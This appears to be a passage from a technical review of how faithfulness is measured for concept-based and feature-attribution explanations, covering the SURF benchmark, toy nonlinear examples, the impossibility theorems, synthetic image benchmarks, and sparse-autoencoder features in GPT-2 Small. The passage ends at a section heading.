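| ICE | TCAV score | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Sobol index | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Shapley value | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Based on gradients | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

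ICE chooses the model's class almost every time, but on average 63% of its probability would have to move to other classes to match the model's distribution. Top-1 agreement alone would have ranked ICE about level with the SAE.

Kumar and Ahuja attribute the poor scores partly to how most of the methods find concepts. These methods look only at images of one class, but SURF uses the resulting concepts to predict that class's logit on every image. The concepts for "piano" must account for the low piano logit of a photograph of a crab, which may contain little that those concepts can represent. This test is useful because a probability depends on all the logits, so an explanation of why the model chose "piano" must also get the other classes' logits roughly right. Someone who wants to know only why a piano photograph got a high piano logit might still consider the test unfair.

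They also point out that MCD and ICE looked more complete in earlier work because those evaluations included a residual that users never see. SURF treats the part of the activation outside MCD's concepts as zero. MCD's importances are already the head's effective weights, so its error measures how much of each logit came from the missing part. That amount depends on the trained network and the dictionary, and it can be nonzero even though the head is linear.

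Using subspaces gives MCD and HU-MCD an advantage that the concept count doesn't reflect. Five subspaces can contain many more than five directions, and a reader has to understand all of them. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only these two methods improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. HU-MCD beat MCD only when both had few concepts, which qualifies an earlier claim, based on deletion, that HU-MCD was more faithful.

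The results on other classifiers were mixed. With VGG11, the SAE's logit error fell to 0.47 but its probability error rose to 0.567, which shows why one error measure is not enough. ICE also had a lower probability error than MCD on that network, 0.616 against 0.738. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the SAE's predictions differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average, while the model's estimates were off by 5.14 years.

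### Importances in the wrong units

SURF treats a concept's importance as the amount by which one unit of the concept raises the logit, but several methods define importance differently. A Sobol index, for example, is a share of variance. Doubling every weight in the head would double all the contributions but leave the Sobol indices unchanged, so no formula that uses these indices as weights could predict the logits of both the original and the doubled head. The index also already reflects how much of the concept is present, and SURF multiplies it by that amount again.

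The appendix to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* describes no correction for this. The surrogate adds the head's bias but does not rescale the importances. For MCD and HU-MCD, however, the appendix sets each importance to the effective weight, on the grounds that this matches MCD's definition of relevance and lets the surrogate reproduce the output faithfully. CRAFT kept its Sobol indices, and ICE kept its TCAV scores. If those were ordinary TCAV scores, each was 0 or 1 at this layer. The benchmark therefore doesn't compare the methods' directions on equal terms, and the SAE's lead is hard to interpret because the appendix gives no formula for the SAE's importances.

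CRAFT's results look very much like a problem of scale. Its errors of 3.19 and 0.878 are almost the same as the fully random explanation's 3.17 and 0.883, but it agreed with the model's top class 90.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation. CRAFT's concepts therefore contain a lot of information about the prediction, but multiplying them by small fractions could flatten the predicted probabilities and hide that information.

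In the 2025 version, Kumar and colleagues gave more direct evidence by keeping each method's directions and fitting new importances to minimise the logit error. On a ResNet-50 without average pooling, with 49 concepts per class, this lowered ICE's probability error from 0.977 to 0.308 and CRAFT's from 0.799 to 0.420. They took this as a sign that the directions may be faithful while the importances are not.

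Fitting did not always help. With ordinary average pooling and one concept per class, it reduced ICE's logit error from 34.74 to 0.67 but raised its probability error from 0.733 to 0.836. The fit covered all 101 logits at once, and it got the others nearly right by fitting the predicted class poorly. CRAFT's probability error in this test was 0.231 before any fitting. When a class has just one concept, that concept accounts for 100% of the variance, so its importance is about 1. The scale may happen to have been closer to the right one for that reason, although the networks and other details also differed from those in the later benchmark.

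Sobol indices and NMF coefficients have no sign, so a CRAFT explanation can never lower a logit below the bias, and rescaling it by a positive number would not fix this. When Kumar and Ahuja tested the methods on a network that labels the attributes of celebrity faces, CRAFT matched the model's yes-or-no predictions only 19.6% of the time, well below the 50% expected from a coin flip. A surrogate that could almost never predict "no" would score about that low, since most of the attributes are absent from most of the faces.

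Kumar and Ahuja could reply that the units are part of the explanation. They think of the surrogate as the mental calculation a person makes to connect the concepts to the prediction, and a reader who sees "wheel: 40%" cannot work out a logit from it. That is a fair criticism of the claim that CRAFT's numbers reproduce the model's output, but a weaker criticism of CRAFT as a way to find which concepts matter most. Reporting each method's score twice, once with its own importances and once with the effective weights, would separate the two issues. At a linear head, the second calculation needs only a dot product for each concept.

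### What a low error would show

An explanation can have a SURF error of zero without making the model any easier to understand. Kumar and colleagues trained directions and importances directly to minimise the logit error. On a vision transformer, this gave a perfect result because the training recovered the head's own weight vectors. The explanation of a "piano" prediction was then that the activation pointed in the "piano" direction. They recommend checking whether such concepts are harder to interpret, and the final paper advises reporting SURF with a test of interpretability.

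A full set of random directions would also score perfectly, as long as they were perpendicular and each direction's importance was its effective weight. SURF can expose a bad dictionary only because the explanation has to use a small number of directions. Comparisons between methods should therefore hold that number constant. Counting each MCD subspace as one concept does not do this, because a subspace can span several directions.

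A low error on familiar images may not carry over to other images either. The head applies the same weights to every input, so a correct account of it should work on any image. Kumar and colleagues fitted explanations of the modified ResNet-50 to Caltech-101, with fitted weights for each image position, and tested them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. NMF's probability error rose from 0.097 to 0.254. When they slightly altered 100 training photographs to make the explanations fail, CRAFT's error rose from 0.135 to 0.679. The fitted explanations had probably relied on patterns in the Caltech photographs to make up for directions that did not match the head's.

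SURF does not apply to intermediate layers, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. Its formula is a fair standard at the last layer because the head computes a weighted sum, but at an earlier layer even the best possible list of importances could leave a large error.

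## Concept importance when the rest of the network is nonlinear

At layers further from the output, the effect of removing one concept can depend on which others are present. A small function shows how this affects importance scores and the metrics that grade them:

g(u) = min(1, u_1 + u_2) + 0.4 u_3

Suppose all three coefficients are 1 and the baseline is zero, so the logit is 1.4. Concepts 1 and 2 could be the foam and the cup in a photograph of an espresso, either of which is enough for the classifier. Concept 3 could be a saucer that adds separate support. A single ReLU implements the cap at 1, because min(1, s) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s).

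### Where the standard methods part ways

Removing either concept leaves the logit unchanged, because the other alone brings the sum up to the cap, so occlusion gives both concepts zero. Gradient times input does too, because the function is flat at this point. Integrated gradients raises both coefficients together from zero and reaches the cap halfway, so each concept's average gradient is ½. The Shapley value is also ½, since whichever concept is added first raises the logit by 1 and the other adds nothing.

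| Method | Importance of concepts 1, 2, 3 | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity, single concepts | μFidelity, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, occlusion | 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −1 | 1 |

As in the earlier example with a maximum, no deletion order is best at every step, because concept 3 is the best single concept to remove but concepts 1 and 2 are the best pair. For insertion, restoring concept 1, then 3, then 2 is best at every step and gives an average of 0.95. This order is the worst possible for deletion, whereas at a linear head one order is best for both tests. Neither row of the table gives the best insertion order, and no method that scores concepts 1 and 2 equally could, because concept 3 has to go between them.

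The scores in the μFidelity columns reverse completely between single concepts and pairs. Removing single concepts lowers the logit by 0, 0 and 0.4, exactly as occlusion predicts. Removing concepts 1 and 2 together lowers it by 1.0, and removing either of the other pairs lowers it by 0.4. Occlusion wrongly predicts that removing concepts 1 and 2 causes the smallest fall of the three pairs. If the correlation covers all seven non-empty subsets, integrated gradients scores about 0.87 and occlusion about 0.33.

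μFidelity has thus become informative about the model, because a −1 for occlusion on pairs reveals that some concepts back each other up. But the score now also depends on which removals the researcher thinks matter, as faithfulness does in the definition by Madsen and colleagues. Someone who wants to know what would happen if the cup alone were missing should prefer occlusion's zero. Integrated gradients gives a better account of why the logit is 1.4 when it would be 0 with no concepts at all.

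Occlusion's perfect score for single concepts is tautological even without linearity, because occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

### Using a later concept as the target

Most concept metrics track a logit, so at an early layer they test all the computation between that layer and the output at once. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, tested fewer layers at a time by replacing the logit with a concept in a later layer. If the later concept is "dog nose", for example, they remove the earlier concepts that supposedly contribute most to it and measure how quickly the later layer stops representing it.

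They ran this test on a ResNet50 with 100 ImageNet photographs. The steps were from layer 1.2 to 2.3, 2.3 to 3.0, 3.0 to 3.2, 3.2 to 3.5, and 3.5 to 4.2. For each step:

1. Bisecting K-means, which repeatedly splits clusters in two, finds eight concepts per channel in each layer.
2. A sparse regression rewrites the earlier layer's activations in terms of these concepts.
3. An attribution method scores each earlier concept's importance to a chosen later concept.
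4. The earlier concepts go to zero one at a time, most important first, and the part of the network between the two layers runs on what remains.
5. The score is the highest cosine similarity between the later concept's direction and the activations at any image position, divided by its value before any removal.

The insertion version restores the concepts in the same order. Kim, Han and Kwak compared integrated gradients with gradient times input, DeepLIFT, LRP and SHAP. Integrated gradients consistently gave the steepest fall in deletion and the fastest rise in insertion.

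The formula for integrated gradients did not guarantee that result. For the function z_1² √z_2 + 0.9 z_3 at the point (1, 1, 1), gradient times input scores the parts 2, 0.5 and 0.9, and its deletion average is 0.70. Integrated gradients scores them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, so the test removes part 3 first and the average is worse, at 0.725. A method can therefore satisfy completeness and still lose a deletion test, and the win on ResNet50 depends on properties of that network.

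It is also better evidence than the original test of the idea. In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) compared integrated gradients only with a random order, on 20 photographs and the five most important later concepts. They chose integrated gradients for its results on C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity in the study by Fel and colleagues. At the last layer, integrated gradients necessarily ties with three other methods on these metrics, so only the results at earlier layers could have supported the choice.

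In both studies the insertion curves sometimes rose above 1, meaning that some of the earlier concepts activated the later one more strongly than all of them together. *Decompose the Model* explains that the concepts with negative importance are added last and bring the score back down to 1. This is plausible, but the same rise can occur at a linear head, so it is not a sign of nonlinearity. For example, with contributions of 3, −2 and 4 at a linear head, restoring the two positive concepts first takes the logit to 7.4, above its final value of 5.4.

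The cosine can also push the normalised curve above 1, even when no contribution is negative. Suppose that two earlier concepts add (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the later layer, and the later concept points along (1, 0). The cosine is 0.6 with both present and 1 with only the first, so the curve would reach 1.67. The curves in the 2024 test also rose above 1, but that test measured the length of the projection instead of the cosine, so the cosine cannot be the whole explanation.

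### How nonlinear is each step?

If a step were purely linear, some of the methods would have to agree. In order, the five steps pass through four, one, two, three and three of the ResNet's residual blocks. Each block has three ReLU stages, so a step contains between 3 and 12 of them. After training, everything else in a block is affine, and a shortcut adds the block's input to its output. A short step could therefore be nearly linear for many images, but the number of ReLUs doesn't show how often they switch on or off when a concept disappears.

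The gap between integrated gradients and gradient times input is an unreliable measure of the network's nonlinearity when the target is a cosine. The two methods coincide for a linear function, but the cosine is itself nonlinear, so they can differ even when the network between the layers is linear. Repeating the comparison with the projection at one fixed image position as the target would separate the network's nonlinearity from the metric's.

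Both versions of the test also use reconstructed activations. In the later study, the relative reconstruction error was 0.56 at layer 3.0 and 0.69 at layer 3.2. A sparse autoencoder had errors of 1.26 and 1.53 at the same layers, worse than the error of 1 that an all-zero reconstruction would get. The part of the activation missing from the reconstruction can change the concept importances when a nonlinear step follows, whereas with a linear head it cancels out of the effect of removing any concept.

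To see how, suppose that the espresso classifier's real activation contains something the dictionary missed, and that this residual subtracts 1 inside the cap:

min(1, u_1 + u_2 − 1) + 0.4 u_3

The logit is still 1.4, but removing the foam now lowers it by 1, whereas the reconstruction predicts no change. A reconstruction can therefore match the original network's output without preserving the importance of each concept. A researcher can check for this by adding the residual back, holding it fixed and repeating the removals.

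### What the impossibility theorems rule out

When different tests favour different methods, two popular axioms cannot settle which method to trust for questions about how a model responds to small changes in a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. One axiom is completeness. The other, which they call linearity, applies to models that add up separate functions of each feature, and requires a feature's importance to depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both.

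In their set-up, a user sees only the attribution and must decide between two accounts of how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to δ. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the account. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method:

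specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves a sum of 1. The reason is easiest to see with one feature. The functions x and 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, every complete method must give the feature an importance of 1 in both. Yet a small increase from x = 1 raises the first function and lowers the second. For models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near the input is compatible with any importance score.

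Two conditions are necessary. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input, which an all-zeros baseline usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with a simple piecewise-linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not. At a linear head, attributions therefore do show how the logit responds to each concept, for the same reason that their faithfulness scores are tautological. (Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as saying that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. In fact it concerns methods that do satisfy both axioms.)

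The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image features were single pixels, so the experiments don't establish how well attributions would work for a few dozen concepts in a late layer.

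The theorem also concerns small changes near a concept's current value, while deletion tests move the concept all the way to the baseline. Completeness makes the attributions from integrated gradients sum to the total effect of moving every concept to the baseline. This supports using integrated gradients to explain the whole change but not, as the espresso example showed, to find the effect of removing one concept. Anyone who wants that effect can measure it directly by removing the concept.

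Querying the model is also the remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within distance δ. With n random queries, a test can have a specificity of 1 and this sensitivity:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the change about 92% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for ten pixels of a watermark, so a joint search over thousands of concepts is infeasible.

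Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how simple a model has to be for an explanation to help. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the user could not rule out from the prediction alone. The gradient is informative when the user knows that the model is linear. If the model may deviate even slightly from a linear one, the gradient becomes uninformative, because a small wiggle at one point can give it any value. It becomes informative again if the user knows limits on both the gradient and how fast it changes.

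These results suggest that researchers should report how stable the gradient is around an input, along with the importances. They also show that additivity doesn't guarantee an informative explanation. For a sum of one-feature decision trees, SHAP gives each feature exactly its tree's output minus that tree's average output. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that this result is uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep, because it doesn't determine what each tree outputs at other feature values. An explanation of such a model could get a perfect μFidelity, with features reset to their averages over the data, and still give no information about the model's next prediction.

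Two other impossibility results have different premises, and neither prevents a researcher from testing an explanation of one particular network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, because retraining can then produce equally good models that rank them differently. Averaging over many models restores stability. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness needs a baseline. For example, if a model always outputs 5, every feature must have zero importance, so the importances cannot add up to the output.

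### Controls for comparing layers

Fel and colleagues found that scores improved at layers closer to the output, but they could not tell whether this was because the explanations were better or because the rest of the network was simpler.

The simplest is to compare each ordering with random orderings and with the best one that a search can find, using the same concepts and the same layer. If A is the area under the deletion curve, a relative score is:

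R = (A_random − A_method) / (A_random − A_best)

In the espresso example, the average over all six orders is about 0.867 and the best is 0.80. Integrated gradients gets R = 1 and occlusion gets 0.25. A search that removes whichever concept lowers the logit most at each step starts with concept 3 and ends up with 0.85. A search that works backwards, first choosing which concept to remove last, finds the better order. A researcher should try both and then test swaps.

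An R near zero or below counts against the explanation. For example, in *AgroVisNet*, two versions of Grad-CAM had deletion areas of 0.356 and 0.340 on images of diseased leaves, worse than the 0.225 for random pixels. *AgroVisNet* attributes this to leaves that fill most of the frame, so that removing a compact region leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere, and treats insertion as the more informative test. That may be right, but the choice of test would be more convincing if it had been made before the results were known.

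At a linear head, R is always 1 for methods that rank concepts by contribution, as long as the orders differ. R can therefore show that an explanation at an earlier layer is poor, but a higher R at the last layer is not a reason to prefer that layer.

Researchers should also report μFidelity at several subset sizes, from single concepts up to most of the dictionary. If one layer scores higher than another when single concepts are removed but lower when larger subsets are removed, the results show only that its explanations are more faithful for removals of a particular size. They should disregard occlusion's score for single concepts.

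A third measurement shows how far *any* list of importances could succeed at a layer. For many random sets S, record the fall in the logit, Δ(S), when all the concepts in S are removed. Then find the list φ* that predicts these falls best by least squares, and calculate the share it fails to explain:

D = Σ_S ( Δ(S) − Σ_{i in S} φ*_i )² / Σ_S Δ(S)²

D is always 0 when the head is linear. For the espresso function and all seven subsets, the best list is (0.375, 0.375, 0.275) and D is about 0.18. Even this list predicts that removing the foam causes a fall of 0.375, when the true fall is zero.

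D has to come from more sets than there are concepts, preferably sets not used in the fitting. With only the three pairs, the list (0.5, 0.5, −0.1) fits perfectly, although it gives the saucer a negative importance and the saucer raises the logit whenever it is present. For a dictionary with thousands of concepts, testing only those active in the image keeps the number of removals manageable.

If D is large, a list of importances is the wrong kind of explanation for that layer, whichever method produced it. If D is small but a method's own predictions are poor, the problem is the method. If D is close to zero, a high μFidelity mostly reflects the near-linearity of the rest of the network, so it is weak evidence for the concepts. Plotting D alongside the faithfulness scores at each layer would show how much of the trend in Fel and colleagues' curves, or of *FaCT*'s larger advantage at early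 layers, follows the change in additivity.

Researchers can also choose a layer without using a faithfulness score. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) fine-tunes a copy of the network to recognise the concept, starting with the last layer and then unfreezing earlier ones. It stops when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improves, and uses the latest layer that still contains enough information about the concept. A linear head doesn't determine this accuracy, so the method can choose a layer before the last one. However, high accuracy shows only that the layer contains information about the concept, which the network might not use.

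The same work replaces TCAV's fixed concept direction with the gradient of this fine-tuned concept model, which can vary between inputs. When Bai and colleagues compared the top 30 concepts with labelled ones, their method's recall, averaged over layers, was 30% higher than that of linear concept vectors. The advantage was only 6% when each method used its best layer, so much of the benefit came from being less sensitive to the choice of layer.

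### Images with known ingredients

The fourth addition is a test case in which the researcher controls what the network could have learned. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides 50,500 generated pictures of cartoon birds with five parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The part designs can be combined in 2,592 ways, and 50 of these combinations serve as classes. Some training images lack parts, and for these the network learns to spread its prediction over every class that still fits. Because the training data includes such images, removing a wing at test time avoids the unfamiliar inputs that ordinary deletion tests create.

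To test an explanation, Hesse and colleagues remove each part in turn and compare the fall in the logit with the part's stated importance:

Score = ½ + ½ × (average rank correlation between importances and falls)

Random importances would score about ½. An explanation fails if it gives high importance to a part whose removal does nothing, or low importance to a part the network depends on. Every method had this weakness across 24 combinations of explanation method and network. Most could find the important regions but could not reliably estimate how much each one mattered.

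The test itself may cause some of that weakness. Because so few of the possible combinations are in use, several different subsets of parts can identify the same bird. If the beak or the tail alone is enough to identify the class, removing either one changes little, just as with the foam and the cup. A method that divides the importance between them would therefore score lower. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, and that a list of importances may be too simple for the real model. Five parts have only 32 subsets, so a researcher could render all of them and calculate D exactly for every bird.

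BagNet, a network that applies a linear classifier to small patches of the image, had the best overall score. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it did well because it processes pixels more independently. If so, its lead comes partly from its architecture, as with a linear head, although processing patches independently does not guarantee that the effects of whole parts add up.

The comparison also depends on how a heatmap is converted into five numbers, one for each bird part. The usual method, as described in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024), is to add up the attribution inside each part's outline. Large parts can then get high scores just because they contain more pixels. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heatmaps of concepts, still uses the FunnyBirds benchmark, with the five bird parts as its concepts.

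Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, control where the class information is in each image. Their 64 × 64 images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In the linear task, each class has its own shape in a fixed place. The other tasks multiply the shape into the background, move and rotate it, or use an exclusive-or rule. Under that rule, both shapes appear in every image, each bright or dark, and the class depends on whether their brightness matches. Neither shape alone predicts the class, so any correct explanation must involve their interaction.

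Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods with random scores, the raw image and two edge-detection filters. Many popular methods did not significantly outperform these baselines, none of which uses the network. Scoring worse than an edge filter is strong evidence against a heatmap. Leaving out part of a shape is weaker evidence, because the network may need only some of the shape's pixels. Two of the paper's three metrics don't fully account for this. High importance in the background is also ambiguous, because background pixels can be suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses the same images, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to test a method designed to ignore suppressors.

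In both benchmarks, researchers control the images but training determines the weights, so they don't know exactly what a network computes. They would know if they set the weights by hand, for example by building a small network to compute the espresso function. That network would have a known cap and a known pair of interchangeable concepts, so researchers could tell that an explanation listing the importances as (0, 0, 0.4) without mentioning the interaction was incomplete.

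*FunnyBirds* could also test whether the last layer deserves its reputation for faithfulness. A researcher would extract concepts at each block of a trained network, calculate C-Deletion and μFidelity there, and trace the concepts back to parts of the bird. Removing those parts from the image would then test the concepts through the whole network, whichever layer they came from. If concepts from the last block had the best faithfulness scores but predicted the effects of missing parts no better than those from an earlier block, their advantage would not extend beyond the linear head.

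## Sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2: two probes and an intervention

Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's activations to find out what information they contain. Attribution methods can then rank the features the probe relies on, but the language model may rely on different ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) attributed the outputs of two sentiment probes to sparse autoencoder features in OpenAI's 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, then changed those features inside GPT-2 itself.

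### Two probes on the same features

The sentences came from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For each one, Xie and Al-Moubayed recorded the activations of an SAE with 32,768 features at the last token in layer 7. Their first probe was a logistic regression on all the features. A penalty set all but about 1,300 of its weights to zero, and the probe classified 76.1% of validation sentences correctly.

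As on any linear model, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input coincide when they share a baseline. For feature j in a sentence x, all three give:

φ_j(x) = w_j (x_j − μ_j)

Here w_j is the probe's weight, and μ_j is the feature's average activation over the 100 training sentences used as the baseline. The computed scores differed by less than one part in 100,000, and the rankings had a correlation of 1. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly treat this as a check on their code, since a probe with random weights would have produced the same agreement.

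They therefore trained a second probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, whose gradient depends on the sentence. Its inputs were the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of validation sentences. The MLP was slightly less accurate, at 73.5%, but the attribution methods could now give different importance scores. The rank correlation between scores was 0.80 for integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 for integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient times input.

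This agreement was not guaranteed, but it is still weak evidence that any of the rankings is right. *Order in the Court* (2021) made the general argument after several studies defended attention weights as explanations because they agreed with established attribution methods. Without a known correct ranking, two methods that agree could share an error. On the MLP probe, all three methods use the same 100 baseline sentences and average over the same 2,000 test sentences, so a chance difference between the two samples affects them all. The size of the MLP's input weights doesn't depend on either sample, and its correlation with each method was below 0.04.

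### Changing the features inside GPT-2

To see which features GPT-2 itself responds to, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested the 116 features one at a time:

1. Run GPT-2 on a sentence up to layer 7 and encode the activations with the SAE.
2. Increase one feature's activation at the last token, by an amount proportional to the feature's typical activation.
3. Decode the result and run the remaining layers.
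4. Record the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful", and compare it with a run through the SAE without the change.

The comparison run separates the feature's effect from the SAE's reconstruction error. The table shows how well each score predicted the size and direction of the change. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

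| Probe | Score | Correlation with size | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Raw weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| MLP | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| MLP | Size of input weights | −0.011 | No sign to test |

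Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests survived correction for the linear probe and two of seven for the MLP. Three of the linear probe's four are the same result, repeated for each of the identical methods, so it produced two distinct findings. Both held up, with correlations of 0.241 and 0.356, when the researchers changed the features at every token instead of only the last, but none of the MLP results did.

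The researchers also drew ten random samples of 20 features each, and none of the 150 tests on these samples remained significant after correction. They take this to mean that the results depend on which features are sampled. But with 20 features, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even before correction, so the test would usually miss a true correlation of 0.26. Across the ten samples, the average correlation was 0.264 between the linear attributions and size, and 0.320 between the raw weights and direction, both fairly close to the results for all 116 features. The two linear findings therefore look modest but fairly stable for this model and task.

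Because Xie and Al-Moubayed measured GPT-2's output and not the linear probe's logit, algebra guaranteed none of these correlations.

### Why the averaged attributions lost their direction

It seems odd that the raw weights predict direction fairly well while attributions built from the same weights don't predict it at all. The likely reason is how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the attributions. For the linear probe, the average over the test sentences is:

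Φ_j = w_j × (average activation in 2,000 test sentences − average activation in 100 baseline sentences)

Both samples come from the same pool of reviews, so the difference in the bracket is almost entirely sampling error. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the test sentences. If its average in the baseline sentences is 0.55, its score is −0.10. If another 100 baseline sentences give an average of 0.45, its score is +0.10. The weight is positive in both cases, but the sign of the score depends on which baseline sentences are sampled. The correlation with direction should therefore be close to zero however well the probe's weights match GPT-2.

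SHAP still has this problem with the MLP probe. Swapping a sentence with its baseline reverses the sign of every Shapley value, so if sentences and baselines come from the same pool, the values average to about zero.

The correlations with size may also simply reflect differences in the features' activations. A feature whose activation varies more tends to have a larger sampling error, and so a larger averaged attribution. Step 2 also pushes features with larger typical activations harder. If two features have the same probe weight and the same effect on GPT-2 per unit of activation, the one with larger activations will tend to get both a larger attribution and a larger measured effect. This could produce a positive correlation even if the probe's weights were unrelated to GPT-2. It would also explain why the raw weights, which leave out activation size, had a correlation of only 0.096. Xie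 and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with an equal push for every feature, but only on 20 features, too few to settle the question.

Attributions for single sentences avoid the cancellation. In a separate test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero and compared each sentence's own SHAP values with the averaged ones. Among features active in the sentence, the sentence's own values correlated with direction at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the MLP, while the averaged values correlated at −0.311 and −0.438. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, which fits the formula above.

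The statistical test overstates how certain the difference is. It treats the 100 sentences as independent, but the averaged scores have the same signs in every sentence, so one unlucky set of baseline sentences could make the correlation negative in most of the 100. Repeating the test with several baseline samples would show how much of the difference remains.

For the size of the effect, which scores did better depended on which features were included. Across all candidate features, the sentence's own SHAP values did much better than the averaged scores (0.414 against −0.269 for the linear probe). Many of the features with large averaged scores were inactive in any given sentence, so zeroing them had no effect. Among active features only, the averaged scores did slightly better for the linear probe (0.285 against 0.202) and clearly better for the MLP (0.371 against 0.077).

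### Baselines that decide the result

Natural sentences aren't labeled with the features that should matter, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in a known way. They deleted the only sentiment word from some sentences and added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral ones. They then used AUROC to measure how well the attributions identified the features whose activations had changed. AUROC here is the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one, with 0.5 as chance.

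While designing the test, they noticed that the original sentence would be a circular choice of baseline for SHAP. For the linear probe, the attribution would become:

φ_j = w_j (x_j in the edited sentence − x_j in the original sentence)

Every unchanged feature would then get an attribution of exactly zero, and every changed feature with a non-zero weight would get a non-zero attribution. Ranking the attributions by size would give an AUROC of 1 for any set of non-zero weights, including random ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed returned to using the 100 training sentences as the baseline. They also chose the unchanged features at random, because choosing them from those with the largest SHAP values would have pushed the AUROC towards zero.

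| Edit | Output moved the right way | AUROC, sentence's own SHAP | AUROC, averaged SHAP | AUROC, raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 70% | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Deletion | 77% | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features, and conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence. The position of the edit could also explain the difference. The inserted clause comes at the end of the sentence, where Xie and Al-Moubayed read the activations, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Deleting a word near the end of some sentences and near the start of others would distinguish between the two explanations.

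The insertion result of 0.792 is also less impressive than it looks, because the averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, did as well as attributions calculated for the edited sentence itself. Perhaps the added clause changes similar features each time, or mostly changes features that have large activations anyway. Adding a neutral clause such as "it was Tuesday." would show how much of the result depends on sentiment.

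The choice of baseline can make a result circular even without linearity. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried to predict the effect of resetting one component of a small transformer to its average activation. The gradient times the size of the change was a poor predictor, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five trained copies of the model. Integrated gradients, with the same average as its baseline and all other components held at their real values, reached correlations above 0.9995. By completeness, when only one component changes, its attribution equals F(actual activation) − F(average activation), the effect McCann was measuring. McCann calls this a "tautological pass". The calculation used 32 points along the path, although a single reset would have given the same number. When McCann used one copy's attributions to predict effects in another copy, after aligning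 their activations, the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69.

Matching the baseline to the intervention still makes sense when the aim is accurate prediction. In a model of the fruit fly's visual system, *FlyHack* (2026) found that attributions predicted effect sizes better when they used the same replacement value as the intervention. The GPT-2 study did not match the two for its ablations. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2, an average baseline activation of 0.5 and an activation of zero in some sentence. Its attribution is −1, but setting it to zero changes nothing. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided a zero baseline because it would give inactive features an attribution of zero under gradient times input, but zero is the correct prediction for the effect of zeroing an inactive feature.

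### Explaining the probe is not explaining GPT-2

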